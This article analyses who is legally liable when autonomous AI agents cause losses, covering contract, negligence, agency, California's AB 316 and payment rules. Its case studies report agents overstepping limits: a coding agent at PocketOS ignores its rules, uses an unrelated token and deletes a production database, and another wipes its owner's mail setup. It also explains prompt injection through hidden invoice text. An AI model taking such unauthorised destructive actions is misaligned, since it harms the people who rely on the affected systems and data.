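# Who pays when an autonomous AI agent causes harm: liability rules, tiered proposals and failures no one can be blamed for

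## AI agents, the parties behind them, and the law's basic tools

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as paying a bill, writing to a database or sending a message. Liability for AI agents is the question of who must pay when one of those actions causes a loss. The agent cannot pay, since it owns nothing. Attempts to give AI systems a legal identity of their own have failed so far, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect this to continue. Whoever suffers the loss therefore bears it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else, such as the company that trained the model or the business that put the agent to work.

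### How an agent acts, and who controls what

According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Software around the model gives it instructions, a memory of earlier work and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result so that the model can continue. An agent's mistake can therefore cause a financial loss directly, for example through a wrong bank transfer, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually costs nobody any money until a person acts on it.

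IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can do, its action-space, and how freely it acts, its autonomy. Action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions. For example, an agent with read-only access to invoices cannot move money, however freely it plans. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how often a person steps in. A person may approve every action, only critical ones such as payments above a set amount, or none, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Different companies control these settings, which is a large part of why liability is hard to assign.

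Take an invented case. An accounting firm uses an agent to pay the bills of a business client out of the client's funds. An employee of the firm tells it to pay the week's invoices. The agent sends $400,000 to the wrong party, and no person looks at the payment before it leaves. These are the parties along its path:

- The developer trained the underlying model. It chose the training data and the behaviour that training rewarded, and it can build in limits that carry over to every product using the model. It has probably never heard of the client.
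- The application builder turned the model into a bill-paying product. It wrote the standing instructions, connected the payment tool and settled whether the software stops for confirmation before money moves.
- The accounting firm is the deployer. It handed over the credentials (the passwords and digital keys) for the client's account, set a spending limit or left it blank, and chose the mailboxes from which the agent takes invoices.
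- The user, here the firm's employee, controls the request and little else.
- The bank is the tool or platform provider. It determines what a given credential allows, which payments trigger a check and whether a payer can still cancel.
- The client is the injured party. It has a contract with the accounting firm and, in the usual case, none with the companies further up, to whose dealings it is a "third party".

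In practice, these roles can overlap. A developer that sells its own agent is also the application builder. A deployer may rewrite an agent's instructions so heavily that it does some of the builder's work. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, gives the example of a customer-service employee who wants only a draft reply to a complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the builder has set it to send without confirmation. If private information goes out, the employee's request explains very little of what happened.

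### Erring agents, compromised agents and emergent failures

The $400,000 can go to the wrong recipient for quite different reasons. In version A, the agent misreads an invoice and, without any outside interference, pays a company the client doesn't owe. This is an erring agent, one that causes loss through its own mistake. IMDA lists several ways an agent can make such a mistake, including misinterpreting what the user wanted and calling the right tool with the wrong input.

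In version B, a fraudster sends the firm an invoice that contains hidden text, such as white letters on a white page. An employee who opens the file sees an ordinary bill, but the agent also reads a hidden line redirecting the payment to the fraudster's account, and it sends the money there. This is a compromised agent. The fraudster used prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads so that it follows an outsider's instructions.

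Prompt injection works because a language model receives the builder's instructions, the employee's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts carry authority. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, therefore describe prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems and doubt that anyone can simply fix it. In their study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with, and often attacking, agents that had their own email accounts and file systems. Some attacks failed, including one prompt injection that an attacker broadcast to several agents. Models can therefore resist, but a deployer has no guarantee that they will. A block on new payees in the payment system, outside the model, works whatever the invoice contains.

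The line between an erring agent and a compromised one is not always clear. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a person who did not own the agent asked it to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its owner's whole mail setup, but the secret remained recoverable. An outsider made the request, but the disproportionate response came from the agent. The researchers named five candidates for fault without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the framework developers who had given the agent unrestricted access, and the model's provider.

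In an emergent failure, harm arises from the interaction of several agents, and inspecting any one of them reveals nothing wrong. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at different companies that observe each other's prices and converge on higher ones, though nobody told them to collude. Testing each agent alone would not have predicted this. The $400,000 payment is simpler in both versions, because one agent made the transfer and the records should show which one.

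### A deleted database: the PocketOS case

A real case resembles Version A, but it involved a database instead of a bank account. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, which use it for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database those businesses relied on, in about nine seconds. There are two first-hand accounts. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the company's side the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab answered for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

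The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to get around the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The key was an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another, and PocketOS had created it to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion command. Railway's system executed the command without asking for confirmation, deleting the volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

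Several parties had each supplied something without which the deletion would not have happened, or would have mattered much less.

| Condition | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| A model that treated deletion as a reasonable fix for a credentials problem | Anthropic, as developer |
| A ban on destructive commands that existed as written instructions and did not stop this one | Cursor's maker, as application builder; PocketOS had added project rules of its own |
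| A powerful token in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS, as deployer |
| A token-creation process that did not make the extent of the access clear | Railway, as platform provider |
| Immediate deletion through the API, although the dashboard for human users allowed 48 hours to undo it | Railway |
| No recent backup that PocketOS could restore by itself | Railway, whose system removed the volume's backups from view; PocketOS, which had no other recent copy |

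The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but conceded that "the path of least resistance" led to one with too much access. Both may be partly right. None of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes appears to restrict its holder to one type of operation, such as editing domains, so a narrower token for the live site might still have allowed the deletion. This would matter a good deal in a lawsuit, because it bears on whether PocketOS was careless or had no good option.

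The instructions are similarly ambiguous. The rule that the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. A lawyer for Cursor's maker could argue that the rule did not cover a cloud provider's storage. A lawyer for PocketOS could answer that a product sold with safety guardrails should not depend on such a fine reading. In any event, as Brinsa observes, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Crane similarly wanted the API and the token system to enforce the limits, so that enforcement would not depend on a model obeying written instructions.

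Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A record of the commands and the token's permissions would be far more useful to a court.

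The loss also shrank within days. On the Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway soon gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. The remaining loss was a weekend of disrupted trade and emergency work. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage, and the law is often reluctant to compensate it outside contract. The rental businesses had bought their software from PocketOS, and probably had no contract with Railway, Cursor's maker or Anthropic.

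Similar accidents came before and after. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed a user's database during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. In September 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

### The law's basic tools

Liability exists to compensate people for harm and to deter it. A company that expects to pay for damage has a "direct financial incentive" to look for risks before release, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Public authorities can also act. More than a dozen US state attorneys general, for instance, have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. But any fine they impose does not ordinarily reimburse the victim, who needs a separate claim.

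Such claims mostly rest on general law much older than AI. In the United States that law differs from state to state, and in the European Union each member state has its own, alongside some common EU rules. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce coordinates legal statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026 it issued a statement on non-deliberate AI harms, which concluded that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

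A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. It is the client's most obvious way to recover its $400,000, because the accounting firm agreed to pay the client's bills and paid somebody else. Whether the client recovers the money, and how much, depends on the contract's wording. The firm may have promised a result or only reasonable care, and it may have capped its liability. Gabison and Xian argue that AI providers and users need contracts to divide possible losses between them in advance. Such contracts help the companies that sign them but do little for outsiders, who ordinarily can neither enforce nor negotiate them.

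A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue even without a contract. The most important one here is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, did less than a reasonable person or company would have done, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. A firm that let an agent send $400,000 to an unfamiliar payee without any check would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. A claim against a developer whose model only rarely misreads an invoice would be harder to win, since reasonable care does not mean perfection.

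Under strict liability, the defendant must pay whether or not it took reasonable care, though the claimant must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Courts and legislatures apply this rule only to limited categories of cases. The main one that might cover AI is product liability, the responsibility of those who make or sell a defective product. In the United States, according to Gabison and Xian, the defect may be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Courts often assess design defects by comparing the product with safer alternatives, which makes the test similar to the one for negligence. Software also has features of both a product and a service, and a claim over a service usually requires proof of carelessness.

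Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed, most often an employer for an employee acting in the course of the job. If the firm's employee carelessly dismissed a warning about the $400,000 payment, the firm would be liable. It is much less clear whether the AI agent can take the employee's place in this rule, because the rule requires that someone committed a legal wrong, and software cannot commit one.

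Damages are the money a court orders the defendant to pay. In tort, they aim to put the claimant in the position it would have been in without the wrong, and in contract, the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. A claim by PocketOS would therefore start from the cost of that weekend. The claim would have been far larger if the three months of missing records had been lost for good, but the company got them back.

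Causation links the defendant's conduct to the loss. A court usually begins with the but-for test: would the harm have happened without the defendant's act? In the PocketOS case, several parties' conduct might meet that test. Without the stored token, the agent could not have sent a valid command, and with a 48-hour delay at Railway's end, the command would have done little damage. Courts also ask whether the link is close enough to justify liability. In version B of the payment, unlike version A, the fraudster's deliberate act comes between the firm's conduct and the loss, and such an act can break the chain of causation. That argument is weaker if the firm had undertaken to protect the client from fraud.

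## Who is legally bound by what an agent does

A claimant can sue only a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that has its own rights and duties. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot owe a duty or answer a claim. Legislatures could change that, as they did for companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. The Law Commission (2025), which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, raised legal personality for some AI systems as an option. It also named civil or criminal liability for what AI does as a possible future project. Legal personality alone would not help victims much, since the agent would still have no assets to pay compensation and its deployer might deny responsibility for it.

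A claimant therefore needs a rule that connects the agent's act to a person or company. Several such rules exist, but they developed separately, and the same act can bind a deployer for one purpose and not for another.

### Contracts made by programs

Suppose the bill-paying agent opens an account on a supplier's website to find a missing invoice and accepts terms that no employee has read. In the United States, the lack of a human reader does not by itself prevent a contract. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual, and it allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable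 to the person to be bound.

Disputes over AI agents are likely to concern that condition. When an online shop's software confirms an order, it does what the shop configured it to do, so the confirmation is clearly the shop's act. The official commentary on the Uniform Act describes such a program as a tool of the person using it. It is less clear that the accounting firm "did" something when its agent opened an account nobody had in mind. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a briefing by the law firm Venable, reports that courts have enforced agreements formed by automated conduct where one side reasonably communicated the terms and the other side's conduct indicated acceptance. On that reasoning, a website's terms may bind a company that sends an agent there, even if no human clicks anything.

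The company could not easily get out of the agent's purchase by calling it a mistake either. The Uniform Act lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with someone else's program if the program gave no chance to correct it, but this rule does not cover a company whose own program erred. The company has to rely on the general law of mistake, where the outcome can depend heavily on what the other side knew.

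In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency by algorithm on a platform run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut off the platform's outside market prices. B2C2's program then used an extreme price that its programmer had set for when market data ran short. Meanwhile, the platform was automatically closing out other customers' positions and had to buy at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

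Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known the buyers were mistaken. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked to the state of mind of the person who programmed B2C2's side, from the writing of the program up to the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone accepting such a price would be acting under a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. It found that he did not, and B2C2 won on the contract. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

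The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody sets its prices in advance and the same request can lead to different actions. A court might look to the application builder or the deployer, though neither may have thought about the transaction. Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on finding someone who foresaw the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop once courts dealt with AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

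### Statements that count as the company's own

Companies have had little success disowning what their AI systems tell the public. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

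*Moffatt v Air Canada* became famous for the airline's defence, which amounted to saying that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The decision is narrower than some commentary suggests. The claim succeeded as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they rely. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

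A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security technologist, contrasts ordinary search results, which mostly lead users to what others have published, with the summaries, in which Google's system rewrites that material. He leaves open whether the ruling will stand.

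English law may give more weight to how a company presents its chatbot. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers liability for false statements more likely where a company presents the chatbot as speaking for it or adopts what the chatbot produces. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, advise companies to tell users that a chatbot may be inaccurate and does not represent the company's views. The German court did not accept a similar argument, so a company operating in both countries would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer.

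### How far an AI agent resembles a human one

In the Air Canada and Google cases, the words appeared on the company's own pages. An AI agent often acts on other people's systems, where the connection to its deployer is less visible. The obvious comparison is with a human agent, such as a buyer who places orders for an employer. Under agency law, which governs that relationship, the person an agent acts for is called the principal.

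Strictly speaking, an AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, set out the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a scholarly summary of American law that courts often follow. It requires both sides to agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control, and software cannot agree to anything. Courts may still apply the rules of agency by analogy, and the most useful ones concern authority.

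Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. It includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's example, a principal asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. An agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has lately been unreliable probably has authority to do so, but one who spends $150 does not. For AI, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a command or a permission setting could show express authority. If a user has repeatedly let an agent do a kind of task without intervening, that history might imply authority to do it again.

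Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that the agent may act. A company that puts an agent on its website to negotiate with customers would find it hard to argue later that a secret instruction had capped the discounts. The belief must be reasonable, so a customer who is offered a car for a dollar could not count on getting it.

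A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the accounting firm learns that its agent has bought a software subscription and keeps using the software, it has probably accepted the purchase. Venable adds that ratification requires the principal to know the material facts. A firm that never reads its agent's records might therefore escape ratification, although that neglect could count against it in a negligence claim.

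The comparison with human agents fails when an AI agent exceeds its authority and no rule binds the principal. A human agent would then be personally liable, and in the courier example would have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent can't pay, and as Venable points out, no one takes its place to share the liability, so either the deployer pays or the outsider is not compensated. Riedl and Desai also note that the threat of liability helps to keep human agents within their authority, and software faces no such threat. It is also hard to tell where an agent's authority ends. They mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. That looks like a clear breach of its authority, but less so during a bird-flu shortage, when the alternative may be no eggs. US courts have not definitively ruled on whether an agent's conduct outside its set limits can bind the company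 using it.

A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Suppose an AI shopping agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would have breached that duty. The user of the AI agent would need a claim against the company, and might never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

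A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent operate on someone else's system. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a shopping agent that logged in to Amazon accounts at the account holders' request. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred the agent, finding Amazon likely to succeed under the main US hacking statute and a similar California law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the court said the agent had entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The dispute then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the reasoning stands, a platform can forbid agents that its customers have authorised.

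In *Mobley v Workday*, the court let discrimination claims proceed at an early stage on the agency-law theory that Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, was acting as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit sees this as a sign that vendors can face direct liability alongside deployers. But Workday is a company with assets and a legal identity, so the case gives little guidance on software that has neither.

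### Whether an employer's liability extends to AI

Authority matters most for contracts, and vicarious liability for torts does not depend on it. If a human bookkeeper at the accounting firm carelessly pays the wrong company, the firm is liable even if it recruited, trained and supervised the bookkeeper well. If an AI agent makes the same payment, the orthodox view is that the firm is not vicariously liable, because software commits no legal wrong. The victim must then find carelessness elsewhere, for instance in how the firm set up the agent. A business could therefore reduce its exposure to lawsuits by replacing staff with software that makes the same mistakes.

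Some writers would avoid this result by extending the rule. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI risks, says that employers' liability "could plausibly be extended to AI agents" acting for designers or users. Schneier argues that a company is liable for errors by the writers it employs, and that excusing it when AI does the writing would reward companies for replacing people with AI.

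The policy argument is good, but a court that accepted it would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by software. It could treat the agent as negligent whenever a human who did the same thing would have been. That test works reasonably well for a misread invoice, but badly for the invoice with hidden white text, because a human bookkeeper would never have seen the text. The court would also have to decide who the "employer" was. "Designers or users" could cover the developer, the application builder and the accounting firm, and each would say another was in charge.

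The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects extending vicarious liability to AI systems under current English law. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and an employer therefore cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. The employer is still liable if an employee uses AI negligently.

The Taskforce's view is not binding, but it carries some weight. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. But the Taskforce was describing existing law, not deciding what Parliament ought to do, so its conclusion does not answer Schneier's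 argument about incentives.

The final statement, published on 7 July 2026, does offer some victims another route, through non-delegable duties. A person who owes such a duty remains responsible even after giving the work to someone else. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The Supreme Court held that the education authority owed the pupil a duty that it could not pass to the contractor running the lesson. Employers owe such a duty to provide a safe system of work, and hospitals owe one to their patients. The Taskforce considers that someone who owes this kind of duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm they had to prevent. This applies even if they were not negligent in allowing the AI to be used, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

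Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example, in which an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. It must compensate the patient, and may then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. However, under *Woodland*, the organisation is liable for the negligence of whoever did the delegated work, so a trust might argue that the patient must show that the developer was careless, not just that the tool was defective.

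These duties are rare. They usually protect people who depend on someone else's care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners, from physical harm. A business that lost money because its accountant's agent paid the wrong invoice would struggle to qualify.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, set by the statute AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers developers, application builders, deployers and users.

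The statute doesn't create a new claim, however, or make anyone automatically liable. Someone suing in negligence must still prove every element, including a lack of reasonable care and a resulting loss. The defendant keeps its other defences, and may bring evidence that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. If the $400,000 went astray in California, the application builder could not use the defence that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular misreading and that the accounting firm had left the spending limit blank.

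The defenses AB 316 permits can come close to the one it forbids, that the AI acted autonomously. "The agent acted in a way we could not have predicted" is a permitted claim about foreseeability, but it is also much of what people mean when they call an agent autonomous. Courts will have to separate the two. The statute will most likely turn attention to what each company did and knew, which should be the focus of a negligence case anyway.

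### Ferguson's view of agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has publicly made a similar argument. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson was speaking after OpenAI agents in a security test had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that he suggested developers should be liable for the harm if their instructions in such tests lead to hacks.

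His comparison fits an agent that carries out a harmful instruction. It fits the PocketOS case less well, because nobody told the coding agent to delete anything. Ferguson's past position also suggests that calling an agent a tool would not make its maker liable for every misuse. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. By Brinsa's summary of the dissent, a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

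Brinsa also stresses that Ferguson's remarks are not law, since no statute, rule or court decision backs them. They indicate how the FTC may use its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and by the end of September the agency had opened an investigation covering OpenAI and Anthropic. Private victims gain little directly, because the FTC Act does not let individuals sue.

Treating the agent as a tool is least helpful where liability depends on intent. The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a system while pursuing an innocent goal, its deployer may not have intended the break-in, and the agent has no intent that a court could recognise. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel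 Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet leave nobody liable under present US law. The Taskforce reaches a comparable result for deceit in English law. A chatbot's false statement is not enough unless its developer or user intended someone to believe it, and either meant the chatbot to produce the falsehood or was reckless about the truth.

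### The client's claim for its $400,000

The client in the invoice example can avoid most of these difficulties by suing the accounting firm for breach of contract. A business that uses an employee, a subcontractor or a machine to perform its contract remains responsible for the performance, so the firm cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made the mistake. This is true whether or not the agent was an "agent" in the legal sense. The Taskforce, in a passage Freshfields quotes, says that a contract presents "no special difficulty" merely because it concerns AI.

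What the firm promised matters much more. If it guaranteed that each payment would reach the right company, the client should win whether the agent misread the invoice or followed a fraudster's hidden text. Many service contracts promise only reasonable care, and then the court must decide whose care to examine. It could ask whether a competent bookkeeper would have made the payment. The client would do well on that test even if the agent followed hidden text, since a bookkeeper would have paid the account printed on the page. Or the court could ask whether the people at the firm chose, configured and checked the agent sensibly. The firm might then have a defence if the agent was well tested and had a block on new payees, but probably not if $400,000 left without anyone looking.

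The contract may also cap the firm's liability. If the cap is a year's fees of, say, $30,000, the client could win and still be $370,000 short. An English court can refuse to apply an unreasonable cap in a firm's standard terms. American courts more often hold businesses to the limits they have accepted, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence. Separate payment rules determine whether the bank must refund the client.

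The firm can try to recover its loss from the application builder under their contract. Frankfurt Kurnit expects AI vendors to disclaim liability, limit damages and make human oversight a condition of the agreement. That condition could defeat the firm's claim, because no person reviewed the payment. The firm might then owe the client the full $400,000 and recover nothing from the builder. If the firm could not pay, the client would need a tort claim against the builder or the developer, because it has no contract with either.

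## Mistaken and fraudulent payments made by agents

Before the client sues the accounting firm, it will probably ask its bank for the $400,000 back. Payment law has its own rules on who bears the loss. These often settle the dispute before any negligence claim, because a bank that owes a refund usually has to pay it quickly and without a lawsuit. Under most of these rules, the customer normally bears the loss if it authorised the payment. Otherwise the bank does, apart from a small share that the customer bears in some cases.

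Agents fit this scheme badly. The customer deliberately gave the agent access to the account, but never approved the particular payment that went wrong.

### Consumer transfers in the United States

Suppose a consumer connects an agent to a personal bank account and the agent sends $2,000 to the wrong recipient. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers most electronic payments from such accounts, including debit-card payments, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. If a family member or co-worker with such access exceeds the consumer's permission, the official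 commentary makes the consumer "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

A consumer probably cannot avoid the exception by arguing that it applies only to a "person" and that an AI agent is not one, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person to have initiated it. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer initiated the payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, the exception applies because the consumer gave that company access.

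Either way, the consumer probably bears the $2,000 loss when the agent simply makes a mistake. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, treats this as largely settled between customers and banks. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is more cautious, writing in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

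A hijacked agent is a harder case. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a hacker makes it with account details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with, or if a fraudster hacks the consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. So the consumer should be protected if an attacker gets an agent to reveal the bank login and uses it to make a payment. But in a typical prompt injection, the attacker never obtains the login, and the agent makes the payment itself with access the consumer gave it.

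The consumer's lawyer would compare this to the hacked phone. The bank's lawyer would compare it to a payment that a fraudster persuades a consumer to send, which Regulation E generally does not treat as unauthorised. The hacked phone seems closer, since the consumer was not deceived and took no part in the payment. Still, a court could decide that the agent had authority and used it badly. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

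A lot depends on the answer, because the limits on a consumer's liability apply only to unauthorised transfers. They appear in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

- A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50.
- A consumer who reports it later bears at most $500.
- A consumer who fails to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement that shows it can be liable, without limit, for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

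Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that if no card or code was lost or stolen, the $50 and $500 tiers don't apply, and the consumer is not liable for transfers made up to the end of the 60 days. A prompt injection that never exposes the login may fall in this category. The consumer would then lose either the whole $2,000 or nothing. Carelessness doesn't change these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card, according to the CFPB commentary. A contract can't take the protection away either.

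The result might also change if the bank supplied the agent. Under the commentary, a consumer is not liable for an erroneous transfer that a bank's employee initiates. Software is not an employee, but it would be odd for a bank to argue that customers must pay for its agent's mistakes when they don't have to pay for its employees' mistakes.

### Credit-card purchases

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z typically limit a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Their test of authority is broader than Regulation E's because it includes apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

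A cardholder can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to make it. In an example from FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a consumer asks for a replacement filter and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. Regulation E may not help if the consumer paid by debit card, because they gave the agent access. A credit-card customer, however, may be able to refuse the filter and dispute the charge. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the customer and, in practice, the merchant bears the loss through a chargeback, which reverses the payment over the card network.

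This can be unfair to the merchant. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets all of the user's instructions but leaves only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The airline sold what the agent ordered. A large merchant may be able to shift the risk of such disputes to the agent platform by contract, but a small one is less likely to have the bargaining power.

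The card networks also promise cardholders more than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorised transactions. That promise helps when a card number is stolen, but it does not settle whether a payment by a hijacked agent counts as unauthorised.

### Business transfers in the United States

Regulation E does not protect the client, because it covers only personal accounts. The $400,000 transfer instead comes under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure to check that payment orders are genuine, such as a password combined with a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer "whether or not authorized".

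When the agent misreads the invoice, the client has almost no claim against the bank, because the accounting firm had authority to pay bills, the agent used valid credentials and the bank followed the payment order.

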